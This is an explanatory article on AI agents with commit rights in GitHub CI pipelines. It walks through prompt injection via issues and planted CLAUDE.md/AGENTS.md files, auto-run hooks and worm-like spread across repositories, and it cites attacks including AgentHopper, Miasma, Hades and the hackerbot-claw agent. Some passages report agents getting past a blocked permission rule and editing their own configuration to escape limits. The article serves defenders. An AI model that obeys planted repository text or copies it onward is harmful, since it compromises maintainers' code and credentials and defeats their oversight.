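# Commit rights for AI agents in CI pipelines and changes that spread themselves across repositories

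## What an AI agent in a CI pipeline can read and write

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing a software project each time somebody changes it. The system that does this is a CI pipeline. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, offers one called GitHub Actions. Since 2023, projects have been adding AI agents to their pipelines. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads material, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (a command line) or git. Many of these agents read text that strangers can write, and some also have commit rights, which let them change the project's contents. Such an agent could act on a stranger's text and commit a change that other agents later read, possibly in other projects.

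### One project and its pipeline

In an invented example, two people maintain tidetable, a small library that calculates tide times for harbours. Its repository is a folder containing all its files and their history, which the program git records as a series of commits, or saved snapshots. A branch is a separate line of commits inside the repository. The maintainers keep the published version on a branch named main and try out changes on other branches. To work on a laptop, a maintainer makes a clone, a copy of the repository with its history.

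A stranger cannot write to tidetable, but he can make a fork, a copy under his own GitHub account where he can commit anything. If he fixes a bug there, he can open a pull request, which proposes his commits to the maintainers. They read the changes and may merge them into main. Anyone with an account can also open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. Outsiders can therefore submit files through pull requests, and text through issues, descriptions and comments.

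A CI workflow is an automated job, defined by a file in the repository, that runs in response to events such as a new commit, a pull request, an issue, a comment or a scheduled time. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that labels new issues. The job runs on a machine called a runner, where an early step usually copies the repository's files into a working folder (the "checkout"). The runner may also hold details of issues and pull requests, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and the job token, a short-lived credential that GitHub issues to one workflow job (Microsoft, 2026).

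### When a step is an agent

tidetable's test step is a script, and it runs the same commands every time. A careless script can still go wrong on a stranger's text, for instance by pasting an issue title straight into a command. But the maintainers can open the script and read every command in it.

Suppose they now add an agent and instruct it to label new issues. The agent reads the issue, perhaps searches for similar ones, perhaps opens the source file that the issue mentions, and then picks a label. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand, and a second run on the same issue may take different steps. In one run logged in *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a permission rule blocked the command an agent was using to publish its summary of an issue, so the agent published it with a different command. This was harmless because publishing the summary was its task, but it shows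 why a maintainer cannot review an agent step as she would review a script. The agent's tools and credentials limit what it can do, and *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may inherit the workflow's file access, token permissions and outside credentials.

GitHub recommends ordinary scripted workflows for builds, tests and deployments, and agents for work that needs interpretation. Agents commonly do four jobs of this kind, which differ in what they have to write.

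| Job | What the agent reads | What the job has to write | Does the job need a commit right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | New issues and comments | Labels, comments | No |
| Review | A pull request and the surrounding code | Comments, sometimes a verdict | No |
| Fixing failed tests | Test logs, source files | Changed files on a branch | Yes |
| Implementing an issue | The issue, its comments, source files | Changed files on a branch | Yes |

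Carefully written workflows follow this pattern. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) reproduces a triage workflow whose only declared permission is to write to issues. In *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide on a personal site, the reviewing agent runs in a read-only sandbox and the test-fixing job has "contents: write", GitHub's name for the commit right. A "yes" in the table means that some part of the pipeline must hold the right, though not necessarily the agent. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for writing such jobs in plain language, the agent runs with read-only permissions by default, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

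An agent's tools are separate from its rights. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, an undated article by the security company Wiz, compares four widely used actions (packaged workflow steps). By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and Google's Gemini CLI Action could both write files and push (send commits to GitHub). OpenAI's Codex Action could write in its working folder and had limited ability to push. GitHub's ai-inference action could do neither. A push only succeeds if the credential behind it carries the commit right. If tidetable's triage agent had a tool for pushing but a token that only covered issues, it could not change any files in the repository.

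Agents also read what other agents write. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues describe three workflows in the repository of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. One agent investigates failed tests every twelve hours and files issues about them. A second reads those issues and opens draft pull requests with attempted fixes. A third examines the results once a day and proposes edits to the other two agents' instructions. Maintainers review those edits before merging them. Without that review, a mistake in one agent's output could end up in another agent's instructions.

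### Text that an agent takes for orders

Suppose a stranger files an issue on tidetable about a wrong high-water time and, below the bug report, adds a paragraph telling the triage agent to do something unrelated to labels. If the agent follows these instructions as though the maintainers had written them, that is prompt injection. The stranger doesn't need a password or a flaw in git, only a place to write text that the agent will read.

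AI agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of tokens (fragments of words) and has no reliable mechanism for telling them apart, as Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. In a conventional program, a programmer can enforce a separation between commands and data. A model receives a maintainer's sentence and a stranger's sentence in the same form, and must infer each time which to treat as an instruction. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which helps. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that models generally do so, but that sophisticated injections still get through.

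How often these attacks succeed depends on the model and on where the injected text appears. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for running such attacks against live workflows, reports that the newest models increasingly resist injected text in pull request descriptions. Wiz advises defenders to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed. This is a design rule, not a measured rate, but it is sensible when deciding whether to grant commit rights, because an agent that usually resists attacks will read so many issues that one may still get through. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) similarly assumes that agents "cannot be trusted by default".

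A maintainer may not see the planted text, because a GitHub issue can contain comments that are hidden on the web page. An agent that fetches the raw text receives them in full. Nakibly and Babo also point out that who writes the text and whose agents read it depends on where it appears. Anyone can write an issue, which the maintainers' agents then read, while the README, the page that introduces a project, is written by the maintainers and read by visitors' agents. For example, if somebody asks a coding assistant to build tidetable into a harbour map, the assistant reads what tidetable's repository contains, including any planted text.

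Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues labelled the prose instructions of 288 GitHub Agentic Workflows and found that only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt injection. They did not label the workflows' configuration, so a workflow whose instructions don't mention prompt injection could still be well protected.

### Instruction files and auto-run files

An instruction file is a file in a repository that an agent loads as guidance from the project. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md, and Google's Gemini CLI uses GEMINI.md. The instruction file in tidetable might contain steps for running the tests and a request to use UTC for times. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Gemini CLI loads its file as trusted project memory, Codex searches the directory tree for its file, and the Claude Code Action directs the model to "always read and follow" its file.

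All this happens before the agent reads the material it is supposed to judge. The order matters for pull requests because the checkout step can put the files on the runner as they would stand after a merge. If a stranger's pull request adds or edits CLAUDE.md, that version is then in the agent's working folder before any maintainer has accepted it, and the agent loads it as the project's own guidance rather than as a change to review.

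A planted instruction file works only if the model follows it, and two of the nine models that Isbarov and colleagues tested did not. An auto-run file is a configuration file that makes an editor or agent run a command when someone opens a project, whatever the model decides. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, lets a project include a task that starts when someone opens the folder, provided the user has allowed it. Claude Code lets a project's settings file name commands ("hooks") that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. Both features have legitimate uses, such as installing the libraries a project needs.

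Instruction files and auto-run files need different defenses. A model that is more resistant to malicious instructions lowers the risk from an instruction file but not from an auto-run file, because the tool runs the auto-run file's command without going through the model. Auto-run files have known names and a fixed format, so a simple program can find and block them. Instruction files are harder to screen because they are ordinary prose, and a harmful sentence can look much like a helpful one.

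### How many agents, and how many can commit

Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that name the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that name the Codex Action and 1,600 that name the Gemini CLI Action. A file can name an action without running it. The search also missed agents that workflows start in other ways, which are a large and growing share. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found that only 42.1% of new agent workflows in the third quarter of 2026 used a vendor's packaged action, down from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025. *GH-AWTrace* lists 25,014 workflow files in 5,051 repositories for GitHub Agentic Workflows alone.

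No study cited here counts how many agents have commit rights. The closest is a study by Ogenrwot and colleagues, which found 9,265 current agent workflows in about 197,000 active repositories and sorted them by apparent task. Review made up 38.4% of the workflows and triage 34.4%. Implementation, which clearly requires changing files, made up 5.7%, or roughly 530 workflows.

The share of agents that can commit may differ from 5.7%, because a triage agent may hold a commit right that it never needs, and an implementing agent may pass its changes to another job to commit. Workflow files often don't show whether an agent can commit. Among workflows that start on an issue or a comment, only 19% declare their token's permissions. The rest use the default set by the repository or its organisation, which the file does not show. Ogenrwot and colleagues also left out repositories with fewer than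 300 commits, so a project as small as tidetable might not have qualified. Agents that only need to read and comment seem to be far more common than agents whose task is to change code, but nobody has published how many of either kind could commit if an injection led them to try.

In the same study, 85% of the workflows that start on an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them. This offers real protection, but it doesn't control whose text the agent reads. Even if only a maintainer can start tidetable's agent, she may well start it on an issue that a stranger wrote. A scheduled agent, which no stranger can start, may still read everything strangers have posted since its last run.

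### A change that spreads itself

If an injection succeeds and tidetable's agent commits a harmful file, only one repository is compromised. The damage may still be wide, since everyone who installs the next release of tidetable could receive the harmful code. But to compromise another repository, the attacker must find a new project with a susceptible agent and start again.

A self-spreading change is a change to a repository that leads an agent or tool to put a working copy of the change in another repository, where the copy can do the same. Suppose tidetable's maintainers also run a project called harbourmap, and tidetable's agent has a credential that gives it access to both. An attacker puts an instruction file (called a planted file in later sections) in tidetable. The agent loads the file, follows it and commits a copy to harbourmap. Harbourmap's agent can then load that copy and write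 it to a third repository without any further action by the attacker. Copies on several branches of tidetable alone would make cleanup harder but would not meet the definition.

Researchers have built self-spreading changes for agents outside CI. The one in *AgentWorm* (2026) has three parts. The first carries out some action, the second installs the text in the agent's AGENTS.md so that it loads again at the next session, and the third passes the text to other agents. These agents exchange messages, and one route relies on a model to reproduce the text, which can garble it, so the design includes a word-by-word check. An attacker using a repository avoids this problem because git copies files exactly.

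The definition also changes what counts as a repair. If only one repository is compromised, its maintainers remove the harmful file, revoke any credentials it may have exposed and publish a clean release. If the change has spread itself, deleting it from tidetable leaves the copy in harbourmap, and an agent there can write it back if its credential allows it to write to tidetable.

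## Tracing how one planted file can reach other repositories

A planted file reaches a second repository in five steps. The file enters the first repository, an agent loads it, the agent follows its instructions, the agent commits a copy elsewhere, and the copy ends up where another agent will read it. A failure at any step stops the spread, but often only temporarily, because the file may still be there when the next agent runs.

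In this version of the tidetable example, the planted instruction file is an edited CLAUDE.md. Most of it is ordinary advice, but one paragraph is an instruction for the agent to add the same file to every other repository it can write to.

### The cycle, step by step

The file enters tidetable for good when it reaches main. A maintainer might merge a stranger's pull request without reading the change to CLAUDE.md, or tidetable's own agent might commit the file by following instructions in an issue. Someone who has stolen a maintainer's password can push it directly. Review before merging stops the stranger's pull request, but it doesn't stop a push made with a stolen password unless the rules on main also apply to maintainers.

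The file doesn't have to be on main to reach a single run, because the checkout step can put an unmerged pull request's files on the runner. Such a run often lacks the credentials that the later steps need. When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger gives the job a read-only token and none of the repository's secrets. But an agent usually needs one secret, the key to its model provider, to run, so a project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests has a reason to choose a trigger that supplies secrets. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to such a trigger so that they could test it on pull requests from forks. A project can instead have a maintainer approve each run. This prevents every attack they studied if the maintainer withholds approval, but an approved run is still exposed.

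Next, the agent has to load the file. Coding agents load instruction files at the start of every session, whatever the task, as *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes. An instruction file is therefore a better place to hide malicious text than an issue, because the agent reads CLAUDE.md even when it is labelling a spelling mistake, but reads an issue only when working on it. The agent won't load the instruction file if the file has the wrong name for the tool (a Codex agent looks for AGENTS.md), if the maintainers have told the tool to ignore the repository's instruction files, or if somebody removes the file before the next run. There is more time to remove it when the agent runs weekly than when it runs on every commit.

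The agent then has to follow the file's instructions, and the evidence on how often that happens is scattered. Nakibly and Babo took the 43 attacks they had found in GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them offline to five models, each acting as the targeted agent with simulated tools that recorded its actions without carrying them out. Four of the models never did what the attacker asked. The fifth, a small, fast model, complied with eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so this result may matter more than the other four. Each model gave one response per attack, and the study didn't cover instruction files.

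The location of planted text can matter more than its content. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed coding agents identical text in three places. In a static debugging file, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed it 8.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.2%. In a log relevant to the task, the rates were 35.6% and 57.8%. In an error message from something the agent had just run, they were 93.3% and 97.8%. An agent that fixes failing tests spends its time reading error messages. The static file was something for the agent to examine, and agents could well obey the text more often in a file that the tool presents as the project's own guidance.

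An attacker can also improve the planted text. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, built a system that poisons a repository, works out why the agent noticed, and disguises the next attempt better. It succeeded more than 60% of the time. These experiments all tested other instructions, such as running a command or inserting a flaw. None measured how often an agent obeys an instruction to copy a file into somebody else's repository, though a file that runs automatically doesn't need the model to obey.

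Suppose the agent does obey. To commit a copy to another repository, it needs a tool that can push, a network connection to that repository, and a credential with commit rights to it. On GitHub, the job token covers only the repository whose workflow is running. If tidetable's agent has no other credential, it can put copies only on tidetable's other branches. To reach harbourmap, it needs a wider credential, such as a personal access token or an app token. A personal access token acts as a user and may reach every repository that user can reach. GitHub issues an app token to an installed application for the repositories where their owners installed it.

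The runner can block an attack even when the agent obeys the attacker's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators of agent attacks with live runs, using 69 ways of carrying out an attack in a pipeline. On live runners, 14 worked and 55 failed. In one case, the sandbox or the network limits blocked three simple attempts to obtain the job token. The researchers then obtained it through a settings file where the checkout step had stored it. They chose the 69 to expose differences between simulation and reality, so 14 in 69 isn't a success rate for real attacks.

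Finally, the copy has to land where another agent will load it, under the right name and on the right branch. If tidetable's agent pushes CLAUDE.md to a side branch of harbourmap, an agent working on harbourmap's main branch won't see it. If tidetable's agent then opens a pull request from that branch, a reviewing agent might load the file before any person looks at it. If main is unprotected, tidetable's agent can push the file there directly, and the next run will pick it up. Fu and colleagues completed this last step in a laboratory, where one compromised agent wrote the malicious text into a new development file and the text then influenced a freshly started agent. They present this as a demonstration that agents can do it, and it doesn't show how often they would.

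### Copies that travel with ordinary work

In the cases so far, an agent has copied the planted file. This is active spread, in which an agent or program uses a credential to write the file to more places. The file can also spread passively, through ordinary branching, cloning, forking or dependency updates. Nobody involved in passive spread needs to run an agent or hold a credential for the original repository.

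Suppose a maintainer has merged the planted CLAUDE.md into tidetable's main branch. The table shows where the file goes from there, and then where its deletion reaches once the maintainers notice the file. "Upstream" means the original repository, here tidetable.

| Where a copy can end up | When the file arrives | When the upstream deletion arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Another branch of tidetable | At once, if someone cuts the branch after the merge; otherwise when someone merges main into it | When someone merges the cleaned main into it |
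| A clone | At the next pull | At the next pull after the deletion |
| A fork | When someone synchronises it | When someone synchronises it again |
| A repository created from a template | At creation | Never |
| A project that follows a moving tag | At the first fetch after the tag moves to an affected commit | At the first fetch after the tag moves to a clean commit |
| A project that installs releases | When it updates to an affected release | When it updates to a clean release |

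A fork made before the merge receives the planted file only when somebody with write access syncs it, either with a button on the web page or from the command line, according to GitHub's *Syncing a fork*. A fork made after the merge has the file from the start. Syncing from the command line updates the developer's local copy, but the fork on GitHub doesn't change until she pushes. Until then, an assistant on her laptop could load the planted file while a CI agent in her fork could not.

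GitHub lets a repository's owner offer it as a template. Anyone who uses the template gets a new repository with the same files and a fresh history, but no further connection to the original. If tidetable's maintainers had built it from a template with a planted CLAUDE.md, the template's owner could delete the file the next day and tidetable would still contain it.

An agent can also make active and passive spread hard to tell apart. In *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) hid instructions in the README of a template repository and presented them as a software licence that had to appear in every file. When he asked the AI code editor Cursor to create a project from the template, it wrote a new README containing the same hidden text. Three other coding assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied it. The agents needed no repository credentials because the developer would commit the new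 project herself. The method is easy to notice because it changes many files at once, and Yeung points out that a developer who reviews the proposed changes can catch it.

Dependencies take more care to trace because a repository can pick up new code without any change to its own files. Publishers of packaged workflow steps often move a tag (a name for a particular commit) such as "v2" to each compatible update, so a workflow that names the tag fetches the new commit on its next run. A workflow that names the full commit hash keeps the old version. Libraries usually arrive as numbered releases. A project that accepts any compatible version may install a new release on its next build, while a project with a lockfile (a record of exact versions) keeps the old release until a person or an automated updater changes the lockfile.

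But a planted instruction file may not work when it arrives this way. If harbourmap installs tidetable as a library, tidetable's files go into a folder for dependencies, and the release may not even include CLAUDE.md. Harbourmap's agent would normally take its guidance from the top of harbourmap's own folder. It might still read planted text in tidetable's README, as any visitor's agent can. *Takedown* (2025) identifies a more direct route, the git submodule, which places another project's repository in a folder inside one's own. Whoever controls that project can put malicious files in the agent's workspace, though a submodule stays at a fixed commit, so new files don't arrive until somebody updates it.

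A passive copy can sit harmlessly for months in a project that has no agent. It becomes dangerous again when the project adopts an agent, or when a developer who uses one clones the repository.

### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

Git records a deletion as a new commit that lacks the file, but the older commits still contain it. When tidetable's maintainers delete CLAUDE.md from main, the deletion spreads by the routes in the table, and only when the same people merge, pull, synchronise or update. Someone who pulled on Monday, before the deletion, and doesn't pull again until Friday keeps the file until then. A fork whose owner has lost interest may keep it for good. If a fork's owner has added her own test commands to the planted CLAUDE.md, merging the deletion causes a conflict, and she has to choose whether to keep her version or remove the file.

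Active copies are worse in this respect. When tidetable's agent writes the file to harbourmap, the copy is a separate commit in a repository with its own history. Harbourmap never pulls from tidetable, so deleting the file from tidetable won't remove it from harbourmap.

The maintainers could go further and rewrite tidetable's history so that no commit contains the file. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, written with leaked passwords in mind, warns that the old commits may still be accessible in clones and forks, through cached pages on GitHub, and through pull requests that refer to them. The company Truffle Security showed that commits made in a fork remain reachable on GitHub even after the fork is deleted. This is less serious for a planted file than for a leaked password, which only one person needs to find. An agent loads the files in its working folder and would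 need a reason to fetch an old commit by its hash.

The text that started the chain may also survive. If tidetable's agent committed the planted file because of instructions in an issue, deleting the file leaves the issue in place. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks they had studied and found 34 still online with the hidden text intact, some more than seven months after they were posted. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. Several maintainers had closed the issue, which takes it off the list of open work but leaves the text for any agent that searches old issues.

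### AgentHopper

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the whole cycle in August 2025. *AgentHopper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a program that uses developers' coding agents to move between repositories.

The spread starts with a repository that contains a prompt injection. A developer's agent reads the injection and follows it, downloading and running the AgentHopper program. The program searches the developer's machine for other git repositories, inserts the injection into their files, commits the change and pushes it to GitHub. When a second developer pulls one of those repositories and her agent reads the injection, the process repeats with the repositories on her machine. AgentHopper needs both active spread (the program's push) and passive spread (the second developer's pull).

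Rehberger designed the injection to work on four coding agents with different weaknesses: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. He wrote a single text with separate instructions for each agent, which he calls a conditional prompt injection. In Copilot, Amp and Kiro, the agent could edit its own configuration and escape its limits. In Amazon Q Developer, a file-search command that the agent was free to use could also start other programs. Using a mixture of these tools would therefore not have been enough to protect a team.

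The model only had to follow the text's instructions once on each machine, and after that an ordinary program did the copying. The model didn't have to reproduce the text accurately or repeat the job for every repository. In Yeung's experiment, the model wrote out each copy itself, which gave a watchful developer many more chances to notice.

Rehberger built in a safety switch that asked for his approval before the program touched each repository. He had reported the flaws to the four vendors, and all of them had released patches by the time he published. AgentHopper was a research demonstration, while Miasma was a recorded attack. The post shows that the cycle could be completed with four real products of mid-2025, but it gives no success rates.

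AgentHopper used developers' agents and the git credentials on their machines. heise online's *39C3*, a news report on Rehberger's later conference talk, describes the same path, from a developer's agent to the other repositories on her machine, and then to remote repositories by git push. AgentHopper did not run in CI, where several things would be different.

A developer's laptop may hold clones of every repository she works on, along with credentials for all of them. A runner that GitHub provides starts clean, usually holds one repository, and is deleted after the job, so a program that searched its disk would find little to infect. The program would have to query GitHub for other repositories its credential could reach, and the job token can't write to any of them. If a maintainer's personal access token were stored as a secret, the pipeline could reach as far as the maintainer can. Some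 organisations run their own machines as runners and keep them between jobs, which makes them more like the laptop.

Rehberger advises developers to put a passphrase on the keys they use for pushing and signing, so that malware can't push silently. This doesn't work in CI, because a pipeline runs unattended and has to use its credentials without anyone typing a passphrase. His other main recommendation, branch protection (rules about who may change a branch and how), applies equally to developers' machines and CI.

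The timing also differs, because AgentHopper can't spread further until a second developer pulls the code and starts her agent, whereas a workflow can start within seconds of a push. GitHub limits this in one way. A push made with the job token doesn't normally start further workflows, but a push made with a personal access token or an app token does. The token that lets an agent write to other repositories therefore also lets its pushes start the agents there.

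### A rough spread number

How far a planted file gets depends on how many new copies each affected repository produces. The spread number, R, is the average number of further repositories that one affected repository causes to be affected. A simple model of active spread is

R = e × s × N × c

where

- e is the chance that an agent runs on the file before somebody removes it
- s is the chance that the agent obeys
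- N is the number of other repositories its credential can write to
- c is the chance that each copy lands where the next agent will load it.

The model and the values below are illustrative. Suppose an organisation's agents share a credential that reaches 40 other repositories (N = 40). Half of the affected repositories run an agent before anyone notices the file (e = 0.5), and an agent follows its instructions one time in five (s = 0.2). There are few checks between a push and the main branch, so nine in ten copies reach it (c = 0.9). Then R = 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 × 0.9 = 3.6. One affected repository leads on average to 3.6 more, those lead to about 13, and those to about 47.

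Outcomes vary widely around this average. The chance that the agent both runs and obeys the file is 0.5 × 0.2, or one in ten, so nine times in ten the first repository passes nothing on. Otherwise, it produces about 36 copies at once, and the chance that at least one of them spreads the file further is about 98%. A maintainer has about a one in three chance of seeing ten planted files in a row come to nothing, and could wrongly conclude that her pipelines are safe.

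If R is below 1, each generation of copies is on average smaller than the last, and the chain dies out. The expected total, counting the first repository, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, or 1/(1 − R). That is two repositories at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, so a value just under 1 can still mean a long clean-up. If R is above 1, the sum grows without limit, though many chains will still die out early by chance. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) contains a simulation of the same mathematics, in which agents start further agents and each makes eight attempts that may or may not win approval. No population grew to 100,000 agents when the average number of successful attempts per agent was 0.9, but 21% did when it was 1.1.

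Because the four factors multiply, the same proportional cut in any of them has the same effect, and growth in one can cancel a cut in another. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) makes this point about trading agents that read a common forum: making a model ten times harder to fool has no benefit if ten times as many agents read each post. For repositories, a more resistant model lowers s, a narrower credential lowers N, and review before merging lowers c. Narrowing the credential is more dependable than using a more resistant model, because an attacker can raise s by rewriting his text, as Yang and colleagues did automatically, but can't add repositories to a credential's list. For an auto-run file that the tool's settings allow to run, s is effectively 1 and R in the example becomes 18.

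Published models of agent worms use similar formulas. *AgentWorm* multiplies five contacts per agent by a success rate of 84% for its most compliant model to get 4.2. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses five factors, including how long a compromised agent remains active, so it can show the effect of revoking the agent's credentials. In the simpler formula here, time appears only in e, so R does not measure how fast a change spreads. A chain of agents that run nightly can have the same R as one whose agents run on every push, but the maintainers of the second would have far less time to react.

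### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that every copy can reach 40 fresh repositories, but in the example the agents share one credential and all write to the same 41. Once the first agent obeys, about 36 of the other 40 are affected and only about four are left, so there can't be a third generation of 47. In an experiment on agents that infect one another, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the reproduction number (its term for R) falling below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. R falls only because most of the damage has been done, and a cleaned repository can still receive the file back. *AgentWorm* allows for reinfection among its agents and arrives at a steady level of infection instead of extinction.

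The formula omits passive spread through forks, templates and dependencies. Suppose each affected repository actively spreads the file to 0.5 others on average, so that the spread would die out after about two repositories in total. If passive spread carries the file to another 0.6, the true figure is 1.1. The added copies can be in projects that don't use agents. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, a blog post addressed to open-source developers, predicts that such a worm would probably end up in many systems whose owners never chose to use AI agents.

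The assumption that agents decide independently is the least realistic. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of malicious skills among coding agents, explicitly makes the usual simplification that every infected individual has the same chances in every round. But an organisation often uses the same model and instructions everywhere, so its agents tend to all obey or all refuse. Suppose s = 0.2 means that one model in five obeys this text, and that all 41 repositories run the same model. Then R is 18 one time in five and zero otherwise. The average is still 3.6, but no organisation would see an R close to that.

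There is some evidence that whether an agent complies depends on the model it runs. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one agent in each team an ideology to spread through messages. A harmful ideology about the supremacy of AI took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Persuading an agent to adopt a belief is a different task from getting it to copy a file, but Nakibly and Babo found a similar split, in which four models never complied and one sometimes did. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise identifies shared prompts and common model versions as causes of clustered failures. Using several models would make an all-or-nothing outcome less likely but would raise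 the chance that at least one of them obeys.

Repositories differ in their credentials too. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of the agents infected in the first 30 time steps infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the further infections. Spread across a set of repositories could easily be more uneven. If 39 workflows hold only a job token and one holds a token for the whole organisation, the average N is about one, but nearly all the danger of active spread comes from the workflow with the organisation-wide token.

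Estimating the factors for each workflow is therefore more useful than settling on one R for an organisation. A maintainer can find N by listing the repositories that a credential gives write access to. The rules on those repositories' main branches give a fair idea of c, and the workflow's schedule gives some idea of e. She can't look up s in the same way, because it depends on the model, where the text appears and how hard the attacker has worked on the text.

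## Judging the threat from recorded attacks

In 2026, attackers put malicious files into thousands of GitHub repositories, and some of those files came with a program that could copy them to more repositories. Other attackers hid text in issues to take over agents that read those issues. A maintainer deciding about commit rights needs to know whether anyone has combined these methods by getting an agent to obey a planted file and commit a copy of it to another repository. A model that resists injections could have stopped the copying if an agent did it, but the choice of model may have made no difference if a program did it with a stolen credential.

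Many of the accounts come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. These companies have a reason to stress the danger, but they also publish commits, file hashes and logs that other people can check.

### Worms that spread with stolen tokens

A worm is a program that copies itself from one system to another. On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma published 57 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and also wrote directly into GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the commits to GitHub. Five of the repositories belonged to one maintainer, Ionut-Cristian Florescu. The most popular was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables. The commit was labeled as a dependency update but updated no dependencies. It added a credential-stealing program, along with five small files or edits that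 each started the program from a different tool.

The worm planted three files that run automatically: session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and a task that Visual Studio Code runs when the folder is opened. It also changed the project's test script so that running the tests, whether by hand or in a CI workflow, would start the program. For the editor Cursor, it planted a rule in plain English telling the agent to run the program, which was the only one of these methods that depended on a model following an instruction.

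The same commit reached all five repositories within 49 seconds, which suggests that a script pushed it. SafeDep then searched GitHub's code for the same pair of hooks and found them in 123 repositories across dozens of accounts. The true number is probably higher, because the search covers only default branches and skips large files.

SafeDep infers that a script pushed the commits with a stolen personal access token, but could not confirm this or establish whether the commits came from a direct push or a workflow run. The commits carried the name "github-actions", the default for commits that a workflow makes with its job token. Anyone who pushes a commit can set that name, so it is weak evidence of where the commits came from. SafeDep also could not establish how the attacker first got in.

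The speed of the sweep supports the stolen-token explanation. A job token covers only its own repository, so reaching five repositories that way would have taken five workflow runs, each with commit rights. The timing also fits, because one of the attackers' accounts created a repository for storing stolen credentials about 25 seconds before the first push. SafeDep concludes that the worm uploaded what it had taken and then used the same token on the token owner's projects. SafeDep also reports that in another affected project, Microsoft's durabletask, the attacker used a contributor's stolen token and dated the commit to 2020 so that it would blend into a dormant branch.

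A week later, *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) described a successor from the same family. Hades collects the credentials on a machine, uses a stolen GitHub token to list every repository the victim can push to, and commits its configuration files to them. When another developer clones one of those repositories and opens it in an affected tool, the program runs again with that developer's credentials. AgentHopper, a 2025 research demonstration, worked in much the same way but needed a model to follow its instructions once on each machine. Hades can spread without this step because Claude Code runs a session-start hook's command without asking for approval.

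Visual Studio Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a folder's authors. Fogel points out that developers click yes by reflex for a colleague's repository, and the colleague may be trustworthy. But the prompt doesn't show whether somebody else has been pushing with the colleague's token. In CI, where teams routinely turn such prompts off, the program can run unattended and read the job token from the runner's memory.

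According to Fogel, the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories in four of the company's GitHub organisations. Fogel drew most of the campaign's details from earlier accounts by Florescu and the security company StepSecurity. Adding the 73 to SafeDep's 123 would count durabletask twice, and may double-count other repositories too.

Miasma and Hades come closest to the full cycle. The files entered real repositories, the tools could load them without any decision by a model, and a program wrote copies to more repositories, where other tools would load them. But neither account traces an infection from a person opening an infected repository to new commits in that person's own projects. The token used on Florescu's repositories, for example, could have come from a malicious npm package. Fogel examined the program without running it, so that analysis can't show how often the cycle was completed.

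A commit's author field is poor evidence that an agent wrote the commit. Fogel found a commit in an attacker's repository that listed "claude" as the author, with Claude's picture. By default, Claude Code leaves the developer as the author and adds itself as a co-author, so somebody had set the name deliberately. The commit was unsigned, and without a verified signature, whoever makes a commit can enter any name as its author. If tidetable's history listed its own agent as the author of a harmful commit, the maintainers would still need the workflow's logs to find out whether the agent had made it.

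### How far a stolen token reaches

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the pipelines of at least seven repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026) accepts this description in *hackerbot-claw*. Even if it is correct, the agent was the attacker, and six of its seven targets ran ordinary scripts.

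| Target | What the attacker exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A check that ran code from a stranger's pull request | Code ran; the attacker stole a job token |
| Akri | A script from a pull request that any commenter could start | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A branch name that the workflow pasted into a command | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A filename that the workflow pasted into a command | Code probably ran |
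| ambient-code/platform | A reviewing agent that loaded CLAUDE.md from a pull request | The agent refused |
| Trivy | A setup step that ran code from a stranger's pull request | The attacker stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython | A branch name that the workflow pasted into a command | The injected command started but failed |

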